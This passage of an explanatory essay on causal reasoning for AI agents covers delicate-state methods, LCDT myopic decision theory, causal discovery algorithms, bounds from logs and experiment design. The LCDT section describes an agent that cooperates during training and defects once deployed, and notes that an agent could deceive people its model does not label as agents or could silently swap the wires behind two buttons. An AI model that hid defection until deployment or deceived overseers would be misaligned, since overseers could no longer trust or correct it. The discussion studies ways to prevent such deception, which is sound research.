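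Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. User preferences are not stable in the recommender simulation of Krueger and colleagues, because users always grow fonder of what they see, and even random recommendations change their preferences somewhat. When Farquhar and colleagues treated these preferences as delicate, the preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Stability is hard to prove, and Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier proposals of the same kind relied on it implicitly.

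The method also needs a great deal of prior knowledge. Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure E[U(a, Z(ā))], because the same user would have to receive one set of posts while their tastes developed as if they had received another. A simulator can compute it, given further assumptions. Otherwise the designer has to approximate Z(ā), either by forecasting how the delicate state usually develops or by freezing it at its present value. The designer must also draw the causal graph, find a way to observe things like beliefs, and make the moral decision about which parts of the state are delicate.

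A more sweeping proposal appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2021. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that plans as if it could not influence anyone's decisions. The initials stand for "lonely" causal decision theory. Before choosing, the agent takes its causal graph and cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It fills the gap with a fixed prior q over its own actions. If h is another agent's decision, the planning model uses

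P(h) = Σ_a P(h | do(a)) · q(a)

which is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a person opens a door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if not, and the prior puts one half on asking. The planning model then gives the door a probability of 0.5 of being opened either way, so the agent sees no point in asking.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception, since an agent that expects no effect on other people's decisions has no reason to mislead them. One of the post's test problems has an agent that cannot tell whether it is in training or already deployed. Defecting earns a reward of 1 in training, where an overseer catches it and the run ends, and 4 in deployment. An ordinary causal agent may cooperate for a while in the hope of reaching deployment. The LCDT agent sees no benefit in winning over the overseer, so it always defects, and its developers find out during training.

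The post concedes that an agent loses something when it can't ask for a door to be opened, and recommends using such agents mainly to simulate other decision-makers. It also concedes that the guarantee depends on which parts of the graph are labeled as agents. If the graph represents a person as a network of smaller mechanisms, none of them labeled as an agent, the cut is not made and the agent is free to deceive that person.

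Critics of the proposal asked what the agent should believe after a choice that plainly changes what others can do, such as burning someone's kite. Its planning model would then predict both that the kite is ash and that the person is as likely as before to be flying it. Defenders answered that the agent cuts the causal arrows only when it decides, and that it keeps a separate, accurate model for learning. When it sees the person without a kite, it updates the learning model normally, but this does not restore the arrow for the next decision. The defenders accepted that the planning model is incoherent when the agent chooses.

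That answer protects the agent's learning but not the kite's owner. An agent that ignores its effects on other people's decisions may do them great harm for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might also delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its future decisions will be the same regardless. Defenders replied that the agent would do such things openly in training, where developers could correct them, and that they claimed only to prevent deception, not to ensure good behaviour. Another objection is that the agent can still change what follows from a decision, for instance by swapping the wires behind two buttons before a person presses one. The agent would have no reason to hide the swap or to mention it.

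Holtman, commenting on the post, notes that it does not specify where the causal graph comes from. The variables that stand for other agents' decisions may be easy to find in a hand-written model of a game, but a model learned from data may use a single variable to represent both the people and the furniture in a room. Someone would have to separate them before making any cut.

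## What recorded data can and cannot show

Once a designer has chosen the variables, an algorithm can use records to look for the causal arrows between them. One of the oldest methods, constraint-based causal discovery, tests for conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. Each causal graph implies a pattern of independence and dependence, so the algorithm can discard graphs whose pattern does not match the records.

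### The PC algorithm on three variables

Suppose a shop's software agent sends reminders to customers. A log shows, for each customer and day, whether the agent sent a reminder, whether the customer visited the website, and whether the customer bought something. The best-known algorithm of this kind is called PC, after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) sets out its steps, which for three variables come down to these:

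1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence, first overall and then with the third variable held fixed. If a test finds independence, delete the link and note whether that test held the third variable fixed.
3. If two links remain, they meet in a middle variable. Point both arrows at it if the outer two were independent without holding it fixed.
4. Leave undirected any link whose direction does not follow from this.

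Say that reminders and purchases go together in the log as a whole, but not among customers who visited the site, nor among those who did not. The algorithm deletes the link between reminders and purchases. Because it had to hold visits fixed to do so, it adds no arrowheads, and it returns reminder – visit – purchase. Three graphs fit this result:

| Graph | What might be going on | Do reminders raise purchases? |
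|---|---|---|
| Reminder → visit → purchase | Reminders bring people to the site, where some of them buy | Yes |
| Reminder ← visit → purchase | People come unprompted; a visit can lead to a purchase and also triggers a reminder | No |
| Reminder ← visit ← purchase | People who bought in the store visit the site to register the product, which triggers a reminder | No |

These graphs are Markov equivalent: they imply the same conditional independences, so no independence test can distinguish them, however long the log. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) calculates the effects for the same case. If each unit of the first variable adds b to the second, and each unit of the second adds c to the third, then the first variable's effect on the third is bc in the top graph and zero in the other two. The agent needs to know whether sending more reminders would increase sales,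 but it can't determine this from the algorithm's output.

The algorithm does better when the middle variable is a common effect. Suppose paydays replace purchases in the example, and the agent sends reminders without regard to when people are paid. Reminders and paydays are then independent overall, so the algorithm deletes the link between them without holding visits fixed and points both arrows at visits. Among customers who visited, however, those who got no reminder are more likely to have just been paid. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) notes that no other arrangement of two arrows among three variables produces this pattern. Records alone can therefore sometimes show which way an arrow points, if the assumptions behind the tests hold.

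### What the tests assume

One of these assumptions, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Averin and colleagues give an example in which each unit of X raises Y by α and directly lowers Z by αβ, while each unit of Y raises Z by β. The two effects of X on Z cancel, so X and Z look unrelated. The PC algorithm would delete the link between them, point both remaining arrows at Y, and conclude that Z causes Y, when in fact Y causes Z.

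The usual defence of faithfulness is that causal effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite the formal result that, for a given graph, causal strengths that cancel exactly have probability zero under any smooth distribution. This defence is weaker when somebody has tuned the strengths. A thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees runs the heater harder whenever the weather turns colder, so the heater's output looks unrelated to the room's temperature. Cancellation is therefore likely in logs made by a competent controller. Near-cancellation can cause the same problem in a short log, since a test may miss a weak dependence.

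The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If the shop's staff had steered reminders towards customers they expected to visit anyway, the algorithm would still treat the link between reminders and visits as a sign that one causes the other. A related algorithm, fast causal inference (FCI), drops this assumption and puts a circle at any end of a link that the tests leave undetermined. In the payday example, it would still rule out that visits cause reminders, but would leave open whether reminders cause visits or the two only share a hidden cause.

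Finally, the tests must give the right answers, which Averin and colleagues consider arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. If a test misses a real dependence, the algorithm deletes a true link, and that error can misdirect other arrows. Three variables need at most six tests, but larger graphs can need many more. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) prove that the number grows at least exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by links of undecided direction.

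Other methods learn more from the data by making stronger assumptions. Suppose Y equals bX plus random noise. If we fit a straight line to predict Y from X, the leftover error is independent of X. If we predict X from Y instead, the error is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it, unless all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). As Ni explains, a researcher who assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise can therefore find the direction of every arrow, provided there are no hidden common causes.

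Assuming that every variable's own noise has the same variance also identifies the causal order, even when the noise is Gaussian. The variable that varies least must then come first, because each later one also inherits variation from its causes. The result depends on the units, though, because recording one variable in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what. Without the equal-noise assumption, the rival graphs fit the same Gaussian log equally well.

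### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers: what one would observe, what would happen if one intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had one acted differently (counterfactual questions). They prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost any causal model, knowing everything in one layer does not determine everything in the next. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

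The qualifier is needed only for counterfactuals. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y always copies it, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual question about the two. Observations alone never settle the results of all interventions, because for every causal model there is another that yields exactly the same observational data but predicts a different result for at least one intervention.

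Bareinboim and colleagues sketch how to build the rival model. If the original variables depend on one another, a single hidden variable can replace all the arrows between them and produce the same pattern. If the variables are unrelated, one can add an effect that never shows up in the records. Suppose a patient gets a treatment if two fair coins match, and recovers if the first coin lands heads. Treatment and recovery are then independent, and each of their four combinations occurs a quarter of the time.

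Suppose the treatment would also cure patients whose coin 1 is tails and whose coin 2 is heads. Their coins do not match, so none of them gets the treatment, and the records stay the same. But treating everyone would now raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. So an action can affect an outcome even if the two are uncorrelated in the log.

The theorem concerns inference without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. They quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage "no causes in, no causes out". Much of their own work derives effects from recorded data and a partly known causal graph.

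### One log and the effects it allows

An agent inherits a log with one action, A, and one outcome, Y. Its predecessor took the action half the time, so P(A=1) = 0.5. The outcome followed in 80 percent of the cases with the action and 20 percent of those without it, so P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | A=0) = 0.2. As shares of the whole log, this gives:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
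| A = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If A causes Y and nothing else connects them, the effect of the action, P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(A=0)), is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Alternatively, a hidden fair coin may influence both the predecessor's action and the outcome. When it lands heads, the predecessor takes the action and the outcome has probability 0.8. When it lands tails, the predecessor does not act and the outcome has probability 0.2. In this model the action's effect is 0, because the outcome has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 whatever the new agent does. Both models reproduce the table exactly, so more entries of the same kind would not show which is correct.

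The log still excludes some effects. In the half of cases where the predecessor took the action, forcing it to do so would have changed nothing. These cases contribute 0.4 to P(Y=1 | do(A=1)). The log has no information about what the action would have led to in the other half. Let q₁ be the share of those cases in which the outcome would have followed, and let q₀ be the share of the cases with the action in which the outcome would have happened without it. Then

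P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.4 + 0.5 · q₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.1 + 0.5 · q₀, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6

The effect is the difference, 0.3 + 0.5 · (q₁ − q₀). Since q₁ and q₀ can each be anything from 0 to 1, the effect lies between −0.2 and 0.8. If A alone causes Y, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.2; with the hidden coin, these values are swapped. At −0.2 the action is harmful, because the outcome would have happened without it every time the predecessor acted, and acting would have failed every time the predecessor did not act.

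The general rule, which follows from an inequality in Ibeling and Icard, is

P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a)

It also gives the ranges for the lawn in the caretaker's log. When action and outcome have two values each, the range for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero. Without a log, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. The log halves that range but cannot show by itself that the action helps. It can still settle a decision when the action's drawback is large relative to the outcome's value. If the outcome adds 1 to the agent's utility and the action itself subtracts 0.9, the agent should not act, because the effect is at most 0.8, whatever the hidden causes.

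### Time order and untried actions

If time stamps in the shop's log showed that reminders always come before visits and visits before purchases, only the top graph in the table of three would remain possible. An agent that could also rule out hidden common causes would then have learned from records alone that its reminders cause purchases.

In the log of A and Y, knowing that the action came first rules out an arrow from Y to A. But the hidden coin is tossed before either of them, so the order of events doesn't rule out the model in which the action has zero effect. The range of possible effects is still −0.2 to 0.8, because models without an arrow from Y to A can produce every value in it.

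For a single action, the width of the range is the share of the log in which the predecessor did something else. The range is 0.01 wide for an action taken 99 percent of the time and 0.99 wide for one taken 1 percent of the time. For an action never taken, it runs from 0 to 1. The log is therefore least informative about the actions an agent would consider when trying to improve on past practice.

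Even when hidden common causes are ruled out, the log has no cases of an untried action to average, so the agent needs an assumption that connects the action to others in the log. If the shop has sent customers between zero and two reminders a week, and purchases rose in proportion, the agent could extrapolate the line to ten a week. The log would not show that people might unsubscribe at that rate. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe how people fill such gaps by analogy, such as expecting a bowl to behave much like a cup. This often works, but it adds a belief about which things are alike.

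### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that systems that only fit data, however sophisticated, cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this does not follow if the data describe experiments and the system can later act. They ask whether an agent could learn to perform new experiments successfully by reading about earlier ones.

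Their agent faced five variables, A to E, joined by a causal graph that changed in every episode. It first had five steps to experiment, enough to set each variable once to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. It then received a cue naming one variable and earned more reward the higher it raised that variable. The researchers trained the agent, a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models), to predict the moves of an expert that set each variable in turn, inferred the graph and then took the best action for the goal. The agent took no actions of its own during training.

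Variable D did not affect variable E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graph structures in the training records. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. An agent that had memorised which variables usually matter for E would not have set D. The trained agent earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest E, or picking the variable most strongly correlated with E.

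Variety in the records mattered. The agent generalised less well with 428 structures in training, and with 195 it overfitted and did poorly. It coped better with a change in the form of the effects. Agents trained only on linear systems still earned over 75 percent of the best possible reward in nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, five of them marked as relevant, the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that set of five had never appeared in training.

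These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The records showed interventions, and the expert chose the starting variable and direction of each experiment at random. The expert also acted only on information the agent could see; hidden information would have made imitation harder. The agent learned a method from the records and got its evidence about each new graph from its own five interventions. When Lampinen and colleagues had the agent watch the undisturbed system instead of experimenting, it performed much worse, though better than with no observation period.

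The designers also simplified the task. Each variable had its own input, each action set exactly one variable, the graph had no loops, and there was time to try everything. The same records would have been less useful if the agent had to find the variables first, or if one action disturbed several of them. Lampinen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the result would hold without such simplifications.

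Passive data can include the results of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. Some records also contain interventions that nobody planned as research. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a draft lottery, which the economist Joshua Angrist used to measure the effect of military service. The lottery cut the usual link between a person's background and whether they served.

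### What explanations add

Records often include explanations as well as results, and these can carry causal information that the results lack. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, agents had to pick up the odd object out. During training, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. They were then tested with objects that were each unique in a different feature. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. Whoever wrote the explanations already knew which feature they wanted the agent to follow.

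The researchers then gave a text version of an odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features earned a reward. Chinchilla could experiment and then choose correctly when the third feature was the right one only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, the examples never showed two failed experiments in a row, and Chinchilla did much worse on texture, which the expert always tested last.

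Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models pick up causal structure from ordinary text in a way that parallels the experimental method, because text from a huge range of contexts lets a model learn which words make a difference to what follows. The parallel is only partial, because an experimenter varies one circumstance independently of the others, whereas writers choose their words for reasons. For example, sick people see doctors because they are sick, and collecting a million accounts of their visits does not remove that link between illness and treatment.

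### Later experiments with transformers

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 small transformers, each trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated with hidden common causes. The models predicted accurately and learned the roles of different symbols in line with the underlying variables. Accurate prediction requires a model to capture the dependencies that the causal graph produces. But a different graph could generate the same sequences, so accurate prediction cannot show that a network has found the right graph.

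A network can learn more when its training data includes interventions. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer on data from many causal models, all with linear effects and Gaussian noise. For some of these models, the network saw interventional data but no counterfactual examples, yet it still answered counterfactual questions about them. They could also read a causal model out of the network's internal activity, and editing that activity changed its answers in predictable ways. Interventions do not generally determine counterfactuals, according to the hierarchy theorem, but they largely do when all the models have linear effects and Gaussian noise. The network could learn this shared form from the counterfactual examples it saw for other models.

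A network can have interventional evidence and still fail to use it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built 50 artificial worlds in which a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X in fact raised Y. Transformers trained on questions about interventions then received four records from a world and had to predict what setting X would do to Y. Separate models saw different kinds of records:

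| Records supplied | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the top row is expected under the theory, since the observations contained no evidence that the correlation was misleading. The four wrong answers in the bottom row are about as many as random noise in the records would cause. In the middle row, though, the model often followed the correlation even though it had two records of real interventions.

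Having fewer interventions does not seem to explain the errors with mixed records. When Xun gave the mixed-record model four interventions alongside the observations, it was right in only 4 of 8 worlds. When Xun erased the observations, the same model was right in 7 of 9 without retraining. These samples are small, but a model with 0.93 billion parameters showed the same pattern. It got the direction wrong in about 32 percent of worlds with mixed records and 6 percent with interventions alone. An agent that experiments while keeping its predecessor's log in view could make the same mistake.

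## Learning the effects of actions by acting

An agent that can act can learn what its actions do by trying them, instead of inferring their effects from a predecessor's log. The lawn agent, for example, could toss a coin each month to decide whether to run the sprinkler, and record when the grass got wet.

### Why randomising works

The coin removes the confounding because the result of the toss doesn't depend on the month. Conditioning on an action differs from intervening only in that conditioning can change the belief about the hidden state. An action chosen by coin toss leaves that belief unchanged, so the averages in the agent's record approach the interventional probabilities. The agent needn't know what the hidden state is, or even that there is one. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) traces the idea to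 the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in the 1930s that experimenters draw the treatment from a known distribution, independently of every other variable.

Flipping the coin also supplies data missing from the caretaker's log. After about 25 months, the true difference of 0.35 between "on" and "off" would be roughly twice the standard error, which is fair evidence that the sprinkler helps.

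Randomising still works only if nothing that affects the grass can influence the coin or predict how it will land. The result is also an average over the months of the trial, so it will mislead an agent that later works only in rainy months.

### When ordinary experience is enough

Most learning agents randomise only some of their actions and otherwise do what currently looks best. Schulte and Poupart argue that this online experience already gives interventional probabilities if the action comes before the outcome and the agent's observations include every direct cause of its action.

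They think the second condition normally holds because an agent is "transparent to itself". A program chooses based on its observations, the beliefs it has computed from them, and perhaps a random number. Hidden facts can influence its choice only through the observations, which the agent already has.

The argument still applies if the agent learns from data that earlier versions of its policy collected, provided those versions had the same observations. It also applies to records of other people's actions when nothing relevant is hidden. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first trained on games between masters, and it could see the whole board just as they could.

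Schulte and Poupart show that conditional probabilities are not enough to judge in hindsight what a different action would have done, even for an agent learning from its own experience. A hockey player deciding whether to shoot can estimate the chance of scoring from past shots in the same situation. A player who has just shot and missed, and wonders whether a pass would have been better, has to consider what they learned about the goalkeeper from the miss.

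The agent must also record the observations that influence its actions. Suppose the lawn agent has a rain gauge and waters only in dry months, but stores only the sprinkler setting and the state of the grass. Its log will be as misleading as the caretaker's, although the agent chose every action itself. A robot could have the same problem if a built-in reflex responds to a sensor that its learning algorithm cannot read. So could a program whose memory influences its choices but is missing from the stored data.

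People often do not know what moves them to act, so they are not transparent to themselves in this sense.

### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino that exploits this. A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. The casino has found that its customers' choice between two machines depends on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking, though the customers do not know this. It installs machines that detect both conditions and adjust the chance of winning:

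| Gambler | Lights | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 | Machine the gambler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sober | Blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Drunk | Off | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

The four situations are equally common, and in each the gambler prefers the worse machine. Gamblers who follow their preference play machine 1 in the first and last rows, so they win (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 15 percent of their plays on it. They also win 15 percent of their plays on machine 2.

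The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30 percent of the time. An inspector who pays gamblers to play a machine chosen at random will average each column over all four rows and get exactly 30 percent for both machines. The casino passes the inspection while paying its ordinary customers only half that often.

Both averages are accurate, but they don't help a gambler choose because they make the two machines look equally good. A gambler who always plays the machine they did not prefer wins 45 percent of the time. Someone who prefers machine 1 must be in the first or last row, where machine 2 pays 0.50 or 0.40, and someone who prefers machine 2 must be in one of the middle rows, where machine 1 pays those same amounts.

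The remedy is to treat one's inclination as an observation. The gambler stops just before playing, notes which machine x they were about to choose, and then picks the machine a with the highest value of

E(Y_a | X = x)

where Y_a is the payoff from playing a, and X is the machine the gambler would have played without stopping to think. To learn these values, the gambler can randomise separately within each inclination. With only two machines, the two averages are enough. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards each machine, so if w is the chance of winning on machine 2 for those inclined towards machine 1, then

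0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w

which gives w = 0.45. The observed and randomised averages determine the best choice together, though neither does so alone.

Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the expected payoff lost compared with the best policy for a player who can see all the hidden conditions. All their simulated players used Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In a second game with different payoffs, machine 1 had the higher observed average (0.40 against 0.15) and machine 2 had the higher randomised average (0.375 against 0.35), but going against one's inclination was again best.

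| What the player uses | Regret in the casino game | Regret in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Own results on each machine | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Own results, split by inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| The same, plus the observed winnings of ordinary gamblers | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The standard method's regret of 150 is what a player would expect from making 1,000 choices by coin toss, so the method learned nothing useful in the casino game. Most of the improvement came from adding a single column, the inclination, to the player's records. This agrees with Schulte and Poupart's argument, because a player who decides by looking at the inclination has recorded everything that influences the final choice.

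The last row of the table adds the causal assumption that other gamblers' winnings show what the player would win by following the same inclination. This assumption is reasonable if the hidden conditions shape everyone's inclinations in the same way. It saves the player from testing the bad choices.

An artificial agent benefits from noting its own inclination only if that inclination depends on facts that its records leave out. For example, a planner that sits on top of an older control system with its own sensors could learn from what that system was about to do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) presents policies that use the agent's inclination as suited to agents that, like the gamblers, have biases of their own and operate in adversarial environments.

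### What trials of one action leave open

Randomising an action reveals its effects, but it may not reveal how the action produces them. Suppose the shop's agent randomises its reminders and finds that they raise both website visits and purchases. Two causal graphs could explain this. Both have arrows from reminders to visits and to purchases, but in one, visits also cause purchases, while in the other, purchases cause visits because buyers register their products online.

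No number of reminder trials can tell these graphs apart. For a reminder setting r, the probability of any combination of visit v and purchase p can be split in two ways:

P(v, p | do(r)) = P(v | r) · P(p | r, v) = P(p | r) · P(v | r, p)

Each product follows the arrows of the corresponding graph, so both graphs can fit any result exactly.

If the agent set visits directly, the effect on purchases would depend on whether visits cause purchases or purchases cause visits. Suppose that out of 100 customers who get a reminder, 20 visit the website and buy, 20 only visit, 5 only buy and 55 do neither. If visits cause purchases and there are no hidden common causes, bringing all 100 to the website would raise purchases from 25 to 50, since half of those who visit also buy. If purchases cause visits, the number of purchases would stay at 25.

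Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove a general criterion for when two graphs remain indistinguishable under a given set of interventions. The graphs must be Markov equivalent and, for every intervention, they must have the same links, ignoring direction, after the arrows into the variables it sets are deleted. Setting reminders deletes no arrows from either of the shop's graphs. Setting visits deletes the arrow from reminders to visits in both graphs, and also the arrow from purchases to visits in the second. The graphs then have different links, so this experiment distinguishes them.

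The criterion requires the experimenter to leave each variable alone in at least one part of the data. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its causes and so, as Eberhardt and colleagues put it, hides which variables influence it. If the agent always randomises reminders, it will never discover that the shop's staff used to send them to customers who were likely to visit anyway.

An experimenter may also influence a variable without fully controlling it. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) relates a causal graph's structure to the conditional distributions that stay the same across interventions. Suppose the agent makes the website more attractive, which changes only how readily people visit. If visits cause purchases, the share of buyers among visitors with a given reminder setting will not change. If purchases cause visits, that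 share will generally change, but the overall purchase rate will not.

The agent doesn't need to know which graph is right to decide whether to send reminders, but it does when considering another way to attract visitors, such as advertising. However, advertising may also affect purchases directly, so buying an advertisement isn't the same as setting visits.

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, considers this a general problem. A robot can move its arm or turn its wheels, but it has no action that means "intervene on X", so it has to learn which sequences of movements amount to such an intervention.

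Lansdell tested this in a simulated room with three buttons, one of which opened a door. The agent first watched a white object bounce around for 20 steps, occasionally opening the door by hitting the right button. The agent then had 10 steps to open the door and reach it, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 practice rounds, each with a randomly chosen working button, the agent usually succeeded. It could not have succeeded by copying the object's movements, because the object could move diagonally and the agent could not. It learned to turn an observed effect into an action of its own through long practice in rooms with the same layout.

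### How many experiments identify a graph

Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments it takes to find which of N variables directly cause which others. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no selection bias, and enough data in each experiment to identify every statistical independence without error.

In each experiment, the investigator randomises some variables and watches the rest. For any pair of variables, there are three possibilities:

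- If the investigator randomises exactly one of them, the result shows whether that one directly causes the other.
- If the investigator randomises neither, the result shows whether a link exists, but often not its direction.
- If the investigator randomises both, the result reveals nothing about the link between them.

In the worst case, every pair of variables needs two tests. Either one test randomises a single member of the pair and the other randomises neither, or each test randomises a different member. If the investigator can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, where N is greater than two, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. For the shop's three variables, that means one experiment on reminders and one on visits.

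Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, is much faster. With eight variables, the agent can number them from 0 to 7 and write each number in binary, from 000 to 111. In the first experiment, it randomises the variables whose first digit is 1. It uses the second digit for the second experiment and the third digit for the third. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises only one of the two. In a fourth experiment, the agent observes without intervening, which completes the tests. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down if necessary, suffice for N variables.

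| Variables in the graph | Experiments, one variable at a time | Experiments, at most two at a time | Experiments, any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 47 | 7 |

These numbers are less encouraging for a real agent, because one "experiment" may require thousands of trials and few agents can set 32 variables at once. The results also depend on the strong assumption that there are no hidden common causes. According to *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025), comparatively few studies guarantee that, without this assumption, a set of experiments will identify the graph. Hidden causes do not invalidate a randomised test of the agent's own action, but they can lead to wrong conclusions about how the other variables affect one another.

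### Making do with few interventions

An agent that already has records can use interventions only for the questions those records leave open. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much interventions add in a simulated domino scene that their system saw only as images. The system recovered the true causal graph when given either 1,800 or 3,600 extra records from interventions, but could not determine the direction of six links when given the same number of extra passive observations instead.

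In that test, setting each variable in turn needed no more records than picking the variable with the most undecided links. The researchers also told the system which variables existed, and the simulator confirmed the exact value of each intervention. An ordinary agent would have neither advantage. Even so, in the wider comparison across eight tasks, the average number of errors in the system's graphs ranged from zero, on only two tasks, to nine.

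*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) tested AI research agents on recovering a causal graph from observational data and a small budget of interventions, and careful targeting mattered. One agent first narrowed down where its remaining errors could be, then requested interventions on just two variables and used the results to identify the last three corrections. Agents that started exploring before they had located their errors could use up the budget without improving the graph. One system stopped searching with seven errors left and concluded that this was the best achievable result.

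Most methods for choosing interventions in sequence assume that the agent starts with an accurate Markov equivalence class. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method that starts with no observational data and learns the arrows, their strengths and the amount of noise together, until it reaches a chosen level of confidence, but it assumes linear effects and Gaussian noise. An agent may not need the whole graph. *DODO* (2025) points to "causal bandits", which use partial knowledge of a graph to find a good action with less regret.

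Another approach is to add a little randomness to normal behaviour. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) had teams of simulated experts follow their usual policy with probability 1 − σ and a random one with probability σ, then trained models on the resulting records to predict how the environment would change next. The experts' unrecorded intentions acted as confounders. As σ rose, the graphs recovered from the data became more accurate, and prediction errors on adversarial behaviour unlike the experts' fell by up to a factor of about 100. Raising σ helped more than adding demonstrations at the same σ, although very high values made the models worse at handling changed environments.

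Across 1,240 trained models, better recovered graphs went with better predictions only because a higher σ produced both. When all the relevant facts were visible, a model without a graph did just as well on the same data. The graph helped when the agents could see only part of their surroundings or when the layout of the environment changed, but a wrong graph was worse than none.

The data needed rises steeply with team size. If each agent acts randomly one time in ten, a single agent does so every 10 steps on average, but three agents all do so at once only every 1,000 steps.

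### Finding what the agent can influence

Random actions are often wasted because the agent cannot affect anything of interest at the time. A robot arm that waves about at random will seldom touch the object it is supposed to lift. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a measure that tells an agent when its actions can make a difference. For a situation s and the next state S′ of some object, the measure is

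C(s) = Σ_a π(a) · D( P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) )

Here π gives every action the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and P(S′ | s) is the average prediction over all actions. If the object is out of reach, every action leads to the same prediction, so C is zero. If one of four actions is certain to push the object and the other three do not move it, C is about 0.81 bits.

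The measure describes the situation and does not single out an action as the cause. An arm that moves away from an object within reach still counts as having influence, because it could have pushed the object instead. The agent can detect an influence under any one policy if the object responds differently to different actions, but ruling one out requires a policy that gives every possible action some chance of being chosen.

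In practice, a neural network has to learn the predictions from experience. Seitzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that picks up and moves an object. They compared how well several measures distinguished moments when the arm had influence over the object from moments when it did not. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Their measure scored 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the simulator's own signal of physical contact and 0.46 for a method based on a neural network's attention weights.

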